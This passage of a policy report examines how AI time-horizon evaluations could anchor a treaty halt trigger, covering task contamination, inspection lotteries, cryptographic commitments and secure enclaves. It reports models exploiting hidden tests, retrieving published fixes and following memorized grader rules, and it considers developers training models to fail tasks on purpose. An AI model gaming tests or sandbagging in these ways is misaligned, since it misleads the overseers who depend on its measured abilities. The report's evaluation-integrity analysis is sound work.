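Difficulty on this scale has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues used METR's tasks to convert it into human time, h:

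log h = slope × b + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. The line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. An analyst can predict the length of an untimed task by finding its difficulty from models' results and reading the time off the line. Liu and colleagues report that such predictions agree well with the available human times on other benchmarks. Horizons computed this way doubled about every six months.

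A fit of 81% still allows large errors, because METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours. If their lengths have a standard deviation of four doublings, which is plausible for so wide a range, the unexplained 19% of the variance leaves a typical error of 1.7 doublings, or a factor of more than three. 80% of predictions would then fall within a factor of 4.7, which is slightly worse than METR's figure for its researchers' estimates. The check against SWE-bench Verified doesn't help with long tasks, because its highest category, "more than four hours", includes both day-long and month-long tasks.

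A more basic problem for a treaty is that the method needs models that can already do the task. Liu and colleagues left out Cybench tasks that no model had solved because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. A month-long task is most useful before models can solve it, but at that point an analyst can't use BRIDGE to tell whether it takes a month or a year. Once a few models succeed, the analyst still has to extend the line about two units of difficulty beyond METR's longest task to reach a working month.

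The relationship may not stay straight over that distance. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so two tasks in that range can appear equally hard for models even though one takes people 15 times as long. If it were also flat between a week and a month, this method could not distinguish between tasks of those lengths.

Developers could also influence the result by deliberately making their models fail certain tasks. Those tasks would look harder and therefore longer, and a rival's model that solved them would appear to have a longer horizon.

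It would be safer to use BRIDGE to find mistakes than to replace timing. When a task's recorded time is far from the time BRIDGE estimates from models' results, the builder can check the brief and perhaps pay for another attempt. The builder should check tasks that look too short as carefully as those that look too long, because correcting only one kind would shift every model's horizon.

### The estimated times in TH2

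TH2 uses both estimates and baselines, as METR did in TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues discuss both methods in the first appendix to their report on TH2.

Timing five attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would have taken 6,000 hours, more than twice as long as all the baselines in the 2025 study combined. METR therefore probably relies on estimates for many of the longest tasks in TH2, which determine whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 80.

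Independent errors in those estimates would do little harm. If the estimates were all off by a shared factor of up to 2.3, the reported one-week horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That is still below a working month, so the error would not have affected whether a one-month trigger was met in November 2026. At the reported pace, the measured horizon would pass 73 hours about three months later and reach 384 hours more than eight months after that. Between those two points, an error of this size could change the decision to halt.

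### Who decides how long a task is?

Inspectors can check a disputed baseline by watching the recording, questioning the participant or paying someone else to try the task. With an estimate, they can examine only the expert's reasoning, and a government harmed by the result can find another expert who reasons differently. If a model completes half of a set of tasks rated at 170 hours, its government needs to argue only that the tasks take 160.

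Outside analysts have already faced a milder version of this problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treats human times as known because its author lacked the raw data, and warns that this makes its intervals too narrow. A treaty could require evaluators to give all parties a record of every attempt, including failed ones, along with the experience of the person who made it.

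The parties could also fix each task's length before any model attempts it, using the median of a joint panel's estimates. The median would limit the effect of a dishonest member. Suppose one expert from each side and one neutral expert all believe a task takes 160 hours, but one says 40 to protect a national programme. The geometric mean falls to 101 hours, while the median stays at 160. This fails if the supposedly neutral expert favours one side. If both governments know which of them is ahead, each knows whether it wants longer or shorter estimates.

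Alternatively, the treaty could leave hours out of the trigger and require a halt when a model completes half of an agreed set of tasks. Negotiators would use human times to choose the tasks, but nobody could reopen the debate over those times after seeing a model's results. The debate would resume only when new tasks had to replace old ones.

Combining estimates with timing may be more practical than using either alone. A panel would estimate the length of all 125 tasks, and a lottery would then select 50 for one timed attempt each, so neither side could choose which tasks to check. At $143.61 an hour, this would cost $1.2 million. If METR's accuracy figures apply, comparing the two sets of times would measure any shared error in the estimates to within a factor of about 1.5 either way.

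The treaty still has to specify whose time to use, because the lottery doesn't determine who counts as skilled. If one country's engineers take 110 hours on a task and the other's take 220, both measurements may be accurate.

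## How can the tasks be kept out of training data?

Month-long tasks are expensive to make and to time, and each is useful only while no model has trained on it. Training data include huge numbers of web pages that no person has read, so a task can get in by accident. *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset for studying how models memorize text, describes contamination as test items, or other information about a test, leaking into training and inflating scores. A leak therefore doesn't have to include a solution. For the booking system described earlier, it might be enough to leak what the hidden tests check, or which rule generated the errors in the old records.

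### Five ways a task escapes

| Route | Usual defence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the task | A canary string that developers can filter out | Filtering is voluntary, and a paraphrase loses the string |
| A contractor reuses or shares it | Confidentiality terms | Evaluators may never learn of a breach |
| The developer's servers process it during a test | An agreement to store nothing, or running the model on the tester's machines | Testers can't confirm deletion, and developers don't want to hand over models |
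| The agent uses the internet during its run | An offline environment | Some of the pages a worker needs will be missing |
| An outsider posts a solution | New tasks with no published solution | The protection may last only until the next model |

A canary string is a long random code that authors put in a file. Developers can drop any document that contains it from their training data, and a model that can complete the code from its first few characters has probably trained on the file. METR staff say in their replies to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that they also keep the published RE-Bench solutions in zipped files to prevent scraping, and ask people not to train on the tasks and to report unzipped copies. A model may need very little prompting to recall a widely available task. Zheng, Lin and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that Google's Gemini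 3 Flash reproduced a public programming task and its solution from the task's ID alone.

The HCAST contributor wrote one task, which METR classed as fully private, the strictest of its four privacy levels. The contributor also had to recruit a tester, so at least two outsiders knew the task. If either had reused its ideas elsewhere, METR would have had little chance of finding out. A month-long task needs 15 people: a builder, a trial tester, five people for baselines and eight judges. A suite of 125 such tasks would therefore involve 1,875 cases of someone knowing a task. If each case had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, evaluators should expect about two leaks.

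Testing also exposes the tasks. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release through OpenAI's API, so the text of each task went to OpenAI's computers. For its private tasks, METR requires zero data retention, a promise by whoever runs the model to store nothing. A tester can't see whether the company keeps that promise. The main safeguard is the chance that an employee would reveal a breach, and employees would probably be less willing to do so if their government had ordered the company to keep the data.

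Evaluators never send hidden tests to the model, but the tests can leak in the same way if an agent finds them during a run, because the developer's servers process whatever the agent reads. GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

If testers run the model on their own machines, the developer never receives the task. This is fairly simple when the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. Other developers would have to give testers their weights, which are their most valuable secret, and a government would be even less willing to let a rival's testers hold them.

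An agent with internet access can reveal a task by pasting parts of it into a search engine, and it can also find the answer online. Jain studied the second problem for Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The study examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair public software projects, and 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the published fix. When Cursor removed the projects' histories and blocked most internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Attempts that retrieved the fix had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without it. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so an environment that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

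A solution may also exist before the task is written. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. If a task was written after a model's training ended, that model cannot have trained on the task itself, but the next model could have.

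Under a treaty, a state that was behind in AI might deliberately leak solutions by posting them where its rival's web crawlers would collect them. This could raise the measured horizon of the rival's next model and bring a halt closer.

### Training on similar tasks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes exact leakage, in which a benchmark's test items enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains on similar items, tunes the model to the answer format or guesses what the grader rewards. Benchmaxxing doesn't use the test items themselves, so it breaks no confidentiality agreement.

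*How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could raise its model's time horizon this way. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had published a description of every HCAST task, and most of those near that length were cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. A developer could buy thousands of similar exercises from a data vendor and train its model on them. If the model then solved two more of the 14 tasks, its pass rate in that range would rise by 14 percentage points, which at a slope of 0.6 would nearly double its horizon.

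Developers have reasons to train models on such work besides improving their position on METR's chart, so the post does not accuse them of doing it for that purpose. Such training may also produce real ability. A model that has practised on thousands of security contests is probably better at finding security holes, and the parties to a treaty concerned with automated AI research would want to detect an improvement in machine learning engineering. The longer time horizon is misleading only if the skill doesn't carry over to other work of the same length.

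MaxxBench gives some idea of how much carries over. It changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updated the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models kept most of their ability, but at a slope of 0.6, drops of this size would cut a measured horizon by a factor of two to three. Familiarity may explain only part of the drop, because some changes may have made the tasks harder.

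LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports an odder sign of training for tests in the earlier Kimi K3, which kept referring to a "grader" even when there was none. LatchBio also found that the model's coding scores were similar to GPT-5.6's, but that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's biology benchmarks. That gap is weaker evidence, because it could just mean that the model is better at coding than at biology.

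A treaty could hardly ban training on ordinary software work. Evaluators could keep the topics of their tasks secret and include so many kinds of work that specialising in one would make little difference to the measured horizon. If a fifth of the tasks near a model's horizon are security contests, and training raises its success on them from 50% to 90%, the overall pass rate rises to 58% and the measured horizon by about 45%. If half the tasks were security contests, the horizon would rise to more than two and a half times its original length.

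### How much leaked answers raise scores

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Scores stayed near those of clean models, trained without the test set, with up to ten copies, but jumped to the maximum with about 100. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, even heavily contaminated models did no better than clean ones, so they had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics.

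Longer solutions were harder for the models to reproduce, which is encouraging for month-long tasks. But the largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. An agent can also benefit from a leak without reproducing the whole solution. If a leaked hint removes the hardest 40-hour week of a 167-hour task, the agent gets credit for 167 hours of work after doing only 127.

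Far fewer copies can matter in the later stages of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

| Fine-tuning examples | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the six benchmarks | 53.3% |
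| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

Three copies of the tests gave more than half the improvement that 80 times as much clean data would have given.

Early leaks may do less harm because models can forget them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions into part of a training run and then continued training for five times the standard amount for a model of that size. Contamination still had a statistically significant effect for questions repeated 144 times, but not for those repeated an intermediate number of times. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh data diluted the effect of contamination. Under a treaty, leaks may therefore be most dangerous in the weeks before a test.

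Exact leakage has also affected released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four public models a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, in one case including a typo, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA with their answers.

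Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment probably lowers scores too much, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items anyway.

### Detecting a leak afterwards

A developer can search its own training data for the tasks. *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes a small language model, looked for sequences of 13 or 20 tokens that the model's training data shared with benchmark questions, then compared the model's scores on questions with and without overlap. On DROP, a reading test, the larger version still scored 81.1 on questions with no overlap, so memorization can't explain most of its performance. This method misses paraphrases. It also requires someone to hold both the secret tasks and the secret training data, and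 neither side of a treaty would want to give its secrets to the other.

Outsiders can look for memorized text in a model's output, as the ERNIE study did. A full match is strong evidence of a leak, but finding no matches doesn't rule one out. The method works best on base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants, and most leading companies don't release those.

Testers can look for signs that an agent has learned a task's hidden rules. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs for an agent to do on a computer, asks for a harmonization in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When testers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It produced what appeared to be hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for Kimi K3. Some could be good guesses, since the usual range of a soprano is widely known. But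 when R40 Research, which first reported the behaviour, edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, the model kept following the old rule, which a guess would not explain.

Testing the model on altered tasks is useful for a treaty because it can expose cheating in either direction. A model that has memorized the answers should do worse on the altered versions, and one that its developer trained to fail the originals should do better. But every altered month-long task needs new hidden tests and probably a new measurement of how long it takes a human. With one attempt at each of 30 originals and 30 altered versions, chance alone could produce a difference of about 25 points, which is more than either model lost on MaxxBench.

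### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote its problems had signed confidentiality agreements and were instructed not to email problems or use certain online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 25% on FrontierMath. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper that day acknowledged OpenAI's support.

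In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many contributors to the benchmark had not known about the funding. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The contributors had kept their problems secret from others, but OpenAI had access to them while the benchmark was being used to test its models.

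According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said they should have negotiated harder for openness, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

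Besiroglu's reply described a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that the set was still under development and that Epoch could not yet vouch for o3's score. Epoch later described a version in which OpenAI would receive the 50 problems but not their solutions.

Several commenters pointed out that a developer that promises not to train on the problems can still use them to compare versions of a model and keep the best. OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o3, but the concern applies to any suite that a developer can run privately. If a developer tried 20 equally capable versions on 30 tasks and their results were independent, the best would score about 17 percentage points too high by luck. Versions of one model tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

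Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It also began publishing separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for those Epoch holds out. The results for Tier 4, the hardest group, come from Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its later post on GPT-5.4.

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
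|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences between held-out and other problems was statistically significant. This is a weak test, though. In Tiers 1–3, chance could produce a gap of about 15 points in either direction. In Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems, which suggests that those problems are easier and could hide any advantage from overfitting to the others. Evaluators building a treaty suite could avoid this difference in difficulty by choosing the held-out tasks at random.

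Secrecy may also have made errors harder to find, since few people could read the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

### Why long tasks are the most exposed

A leak distorts results more in a small suite. Suppose a model passes 40% of the tasks near its horizon without having seen the answers, and the answers to ten typical tasks then leak into its training data. In a suite with 125 such tasks, its pass rate rises to about 45% and its measured horizon increases by a quarter. With only 30 tasks, its pass rate rises to 60% and its measured horizon is two and a half times the true value, so a model with a true horizon of 67 hours would appear to reach a working month.

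Every new model also has to be tested on the same tasks. METR added eight models from three companies to its chart between 3 February and 8 May 2026. At six runs per task, that means sending each task out 48 times. If testing one model carried a 1% chance of leaking the suite, the chance of at least one leak would reach 26% after 30 models. Each run of a month-long task would also expose much more than a run of a short one, because the agent might spend 33 hours reading the files, trying solutions and seeing which fail.

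When an eight-hour task leaks, one new human baseline for its replacement costs about $1,150 and takes a day. For a month-long task, the baseline alone costs $24,000 and takes a month, so evaluators would be tempted to keep a task that they only suspected had leaked. They could reduce exposure by reserving most of the long tasks for models that do well on shorter ones. This would avoid many unnecessary tests, but the long tasks would still go to the developers closest to the trigger, who have the most to gain from keeping a copy.

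## How could a rival state trust tasks it is not allowed to see?

Suppose American evaluators write 40 month-long tasks and use them to test the leading Chinese model. They report a time horizon of 180 hours, which exceeds the treaty's one-month trigger and obliges China to halt. The Chinese government has never read the tasks. It may suspect that the tasks really take a skilled engineer 100 hours, or that the evaluators chose problems on which the Chinese model does well. It may also suspect that American laboratories have copies of the tasks and trained their own models to fail them.

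The evaluators could answer the first two suspicions by handing over the tasks, but the Chinese laboratory could then train its next model to fail them. The evaluators would need 40 new tasks, which would raise the same suspicions.

### Proving that nobody changed a task

A cryptographic commitment lets evaluators show that they did not adjust a task after seeing the results. They put everything that affects the score into one file, including the brief, the data, the hidden tests and the human time. They then run the file through a hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, which produces a short fingerprint of 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The evaluators publish the fingerprint before the test. If they later release the file, anyone can recompute the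 fingerprint and check that it matches the published one.

Each file should also contain a long random number. Without it, a rival who guessed the contents of a short file could confirm the guess by hashing it. Publishing a separate fingerprint for each task lets the evaluators open one task without revealing the rest. The treaty should also fix the number of tasks and require evaluators to use them all. Otherwise they could commit to 60 tasks and count only the 40 that gave the result they wanted.

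A commitment proves only that the task file has not changed since the commitment was made. It does not show whether the stated human completion time is true or whether a laboratory has a copy of the task.

### Opening some tasks at random

Commitments are more useful if the rival can inspect some of the tasks. The evaluators commit to all 40 tasks, a lottery picks a few, and the rival's inspectors read those in full, try them, and question the people who did the human baselines.

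Neither side should control the lottery. Each chooses a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, the sides reveal their numbers, and a public program uses the sum to select the tasks. The selection is random if either number is random. The side that reveals second can work out the selection before revealing its number, though, and might refuse to continue if it dislikes the tasks. The treaty would have to penalize a refusal as heavily as a failed inspection. Officials in the same room could avoid the problem by drawing numbered balls.

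If 10 of the 40 tasks are rigged and inspectors open 12, the chance that they miss every rigged task is:

(30/40) × (29/39) × … × (19/29) = 1.5%

Each fraction is the chance that the next task is honest, given that all the earlier ones were. The table repeats the calculation for less ambitious cheating. It assumes that the model would pass half of the honest tasks and all of the rigged ones, and that the slope of its success curve is 0.6.

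| Rigged tasks out of 40 | Chance that 12 openings miss them all | Effect on the measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 12% longer |
| 5 | 15% | a third longer |
| 10 | 1.5% | 80% longer |

A cheat would therefore do better to rig five tasks than ten. Rigging five would push a model with a true horizon of 130 hours past a one-month trigger. Inspectors would have to open 18 of the 40 tasks to bring the chance of missing all five below 5%.

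The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every rigged task they open. If they recognise only half, their chance of missing all ten rigged tasks rises from 1.5% to 18%. False human times are especially hard to detect. Inspectors can pay their own engineers to do the 12 tasks, but people's times vary so much that, with one attempt per task on each side, the comparison would reveal an error shared by all the tasks only if it exceeded a factor of about two. Evaluators who overstated every task's length by 50% would probably go undetected.

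Inspected tasks also have to be replaced, because the rival can train on whatever its inspectors have read. Running one baseline for each of 12 replacements would cost about $290,000, not including the cost of building them. Until the replacements were ready, the suite would have 28 tasks, and the 95% range for a horizon would widen from a factor of 2.0 to a factor of 2.4 in either direction.

Inspection uses up a smaller share of a larger suite. If a quarter of the tasks in a 125-task suite were rigged, inspectors who opened 12 at random would miss all the rigged ones only 2.7% of the time. The suite would lose about a tenth of its tasks, compared with nearly a third for a smaller suite.

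### Letting each side write tasks

Alternatively, each country could write 20 of the 40 tasks. Each government would then know that its own half is not rigged. A model's horizon should be about the same on both halves, so a large difference would be a warning sign.

The warning is weak in a small suite. With 20 tasks in each half, the two horizons would have to differ by a factor of about four before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with a little over two for 125 tasks split evenly.

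The parties would also need a rule for cases where the two halves give different results. Suppose a Chinese model has a horizon of 100 hours on the Chinese tasks and 250 on the American ones. If a halt requires both horizons to be over 167 hours, China can prevent it by writing tasks that no model can solve. If one is enough, the United States can cause a halt by writing easy tasks and exaggerating their length. The geometric mean is 158 hours, just under the 167-hour trigger, but either government could move it by changing its own tasks.

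Neither government can show that its own laboratories haven't seen the half of the tasks it wrote. Testing each country's models only on the other country's tasks would solve that problem, but the tasks would then be written by the rival, who most wants the model to pass. Joint teams could write fairer tasks, since each side would see the other's tricks. But both countries would then know every task, and if both wanted to keep developing AI, both could secretly train their models to fail.

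### Revealing tasks after they retire

Once evaluators retire a task, they can give it to the rival state, along with recordings of the people who did it. The rival can then check the file against the earlier fingerprint, read the hidden tests and time its own engineers on the task. This is a much better check than a fingerprint alone, and it doesn't use up any active tasks.

Disclosure comes late, however. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the tasks retire a year after a test, the leading horizon will have grown tenfold by the time the rival finds that the tasks were rigged. A country that was unfairly made to halt can't get that year back. Later disclosure is therefore useful mainly as a deterrent, and it deters only while both governments expect the treaty to last long enough for exposure to matter.

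Retired tasks also show the rival what the evaluators tend to test. A laboratory could use them to build training exercises similar to the tasks still in use.

### Testing inside locked hardware

The techniques described so far help a rival judge the tasks, but they don't stop a developer from copying tasks during a test on its own servers. Evaluators could avoid that by running the model themselves, but developers won't hand over the weights. *Position* (2025), which argues that outside evaluations need privacy on both sides, notes that the weights of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and that governments increasingly treat protecting them as a national concern.

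A secure enclave offers a way to keep both secrets. It is a locked compartment in a processor, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as protecting code and data even from the machine's owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use one:

1. The enclave starts, and the chip computes fingerprints of the software in it. The chip signs them with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed statement is called an attestation.
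2. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts.
3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the test. Both encrypt their files so that only the enclave can read them.
4. After both parties approve the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

Developers usually want to hide some of the code that runs the model as well. Trask and colleagues let them black out parts of it only if an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

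OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. In place of their secrets, the parties used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, of which moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds.

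The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

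Some of the protection still depended on trusting Google. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that were too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code but agreed to go ahead. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. A government that had to halt its AI programme because of the result would have more reason to object than AVERI, which was working with Google voluntarily.

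In *Attestable Audits*, a design from the University of Cambridge (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave publishes a signed record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the dataset. If the code and dataset fingerprints match commitments that evaluators published months earlier, a rival can be fairly sure that this model earned this score on those tasks, without reading any of them. The record cannot show that the tasks were fair or that the model performed as well as it could, and the developer may have a stronger model elsewhere.

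### Could an enclave run a month-long task?

In all three of these trials, a model answered prompts. None of them ran an agent on a long task.

Speed is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second in an enclave on ordinary processors, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. The longest agent runs mentioned earlier exceed 20 million tokens. If the model had to write every token, 20 million would take four months at the slower speed and 28 hours at the faster one.

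Newer chips remove most of this delay. The 2026 pilot used NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with a built-in enclave, and Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%. Schnabl and colleagues expected about a fivefold overhead with suitable GPUs. Even a fivefold overhead would be tolerable, since a 33-hour attempt would then take about a week.

Model size is a harder problem. The pilot ran on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 H100s just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many enclaves as the next step. According to the 2024 pilot's report, such clusters could leak information about a model through the timing of messages between chips.

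An agent's working environment has to be inside the protected area too. For the booking system described earlier, that means the servers, the patient records, the simulated colleague and the stored copy of the web. Any part left outside would receive messages from the agent that could reveal the task.

Deciding who may read the logs would also be difficult. Staff need them to tell a crashed server from a failed attempt, and reviewers need them to find reward hacking. But 250 attempts of 20 million tokens each would give the evaluators five billion tokens of a frontier model's work, which their country's laboratories could use to train their own models to imitate that model. A second model inside the enclave could read the logs and report only a verdict on each run. The parties would then have to agree on which model to use and on what to do when a verdict looks wrong.

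### Who made the chips?

Trask and colleagues say that enclaves do not remove the need for trust. The protection fails if the chip's manufacturer and the company running the data centre work together. In the 2026 pilot, the chips came from Intel and NVIDIA, and Google ran the data centre. All three are American, so the US government could order them to work together, and the Chinese government would have little reason to assume that they wouldn't.

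Running each test twice, on chips from two manufacturers, would let each government rely on the result from the chip it trusts. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this but point out that one broken enclave is enough to leak the secrets. Suppose each type of chip independently has a 5% chance of a hidden weakness. The chance that both results are open to forgery is then only 0.25%, but the chance that the tasks or the weights leak rises from 5% to almost 10%.

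Opinions differ on how well enclaves resist someone with physical access to the machine. Trask and colleagues say that a data centre operator who inspected the memory would find only encrypted data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, reports that recent designs have given up resistance to physical attacks to run faster, so users must also trust the operator to guard the machines. The survey seems the better guide for a treaty, since an intelligence service could spend months with the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that attackers can learn secrets from a chip's power use and timing, and that owners have to replace the hardware if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete.

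Guards can make up for some of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, but greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. In a test of month-long tasks, officials from both countries could watch the machines around the clock, keep them disconnected from outside networks and destroy the disks afterwards. A treaty could also combine methods that fail in different ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) organises more than 20 mechanisms into six layers, each with a mechanism for every part of the verification problem, and lists the research still needed.

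### Lessons from arms control

States have often had to rely on measurements that a rival could have falsified. Three of their solutions resemble parts of this problem.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tests the laboratories that analyse its samples. Twice a year it sends them samples that another laboratory has spiked with chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The laboratories have 15 days to identify the chemicals, and a laboratory fails if it reports one that isn't there. When inspectors collect real samples, at least two approved laboratories analyse them.

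A treaty on AI could test its evaluators in a similar way. Institutes from several countries would run the same public model on the same retired tasks, and any whose results were far from the rest would lose their approval. The comparison doesn't extend to testing the models themselves, because a developer close to a halt trigger wants its model to do badly, while a chemical laboratory wants to do well. Also, nobody knows a task's true length as precisely as a chemist knows the contents of a sample they mixed, and the chemist can make another sample fairly cheaply.

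Nuclear warhead inspectors face a problem similar to that of secret tasks. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but detailed measurements would reveal its design. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a device called an information barrier. It measures the radiation from a closed container, compares a few properties, such as plutonium mass, with agreed limits, and shows only a green or a red light.

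The host fears that the device contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors fear that it always shows a green light. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The same method could work for the servers in an AI test. If the parties bought 20 from ordinary commercial stock and each side dismantled a few at random, anyone who tampered with the servers would risk being caught. A flaw in the chip's design could still go unnoticed, because all 20 would share it.

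An information barrier works for warheads because both sides accept the physics and the limits it uses, but no instrument can confirm that a sealed task takes a month. The warhead devices also have not gone beyond prototypes and exercises, and no treaty has yet used one to verify that a country has dismantled its warheads.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty solves this differently, by giving all member states the data. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates, with about 300 stations that listen for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna sends member states the raw data and its own analysis, and each government decides for itself whether someone has tested a bomb.

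Evaluators could likewise give every party the result and rated length of each task, without the task itself. Each government could then compute the horizon by its preferred method and see how much the choice of method mattered. The parties could not share the tasks themselves this way because, unlike seismic data, a secret task becomes less useful once many governments have read it. Falsified results could also be harder to detect. Stations in many countries record the same explosion, so one falsified reading stands out, but a test of an AI model may leave a single log, on machines that one party controls.

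### Who would hold the tasks and run the test?

Someone has to keep the tasks between tests, and an international agency might be more acceptable than either country's own institute. But its neutrality would not guarantee that the tasks were sound. Both governments would also have to trust its staff, though each would have a strong reason to recruit informants among them. The agency would need engineers who could build month-long tasks, many of whom work in the countries it would be testing.

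The agency could divide the work so that each person knows less about the tests. One team would write the tasks, another would organise the human baselines, and a third would run the tests. A lottery would choose the tasks at the last moment, so a laboratory that had obtained 20 tasks from a pool of 200 would find only about four of them in a test of 40. But building a pool of 200 tasks would cost far more than building only the 40 needed for a test.

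The agency could encrypt the archive of tasks and split the key into three shares, one for itself and one for each government. If opening the archive takes all three shares, either government can block a test by withholding its own. If any two are enough, the agency and one government can open the archive without the other knowing. The second risk may be more acceptable, because cameras and seals can reveal an unauthorised opening, while a blocked test produces no result. Neither arrangement stops the people who wrote or timed the tasks from remembering them.

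The test would most likely take place in the developer's own country, since no government would want its best model's weights to leave the country. If the developer's government supplied the building and power, the agency would bring the servers and the encrypted tasks, and the rival would send observers.

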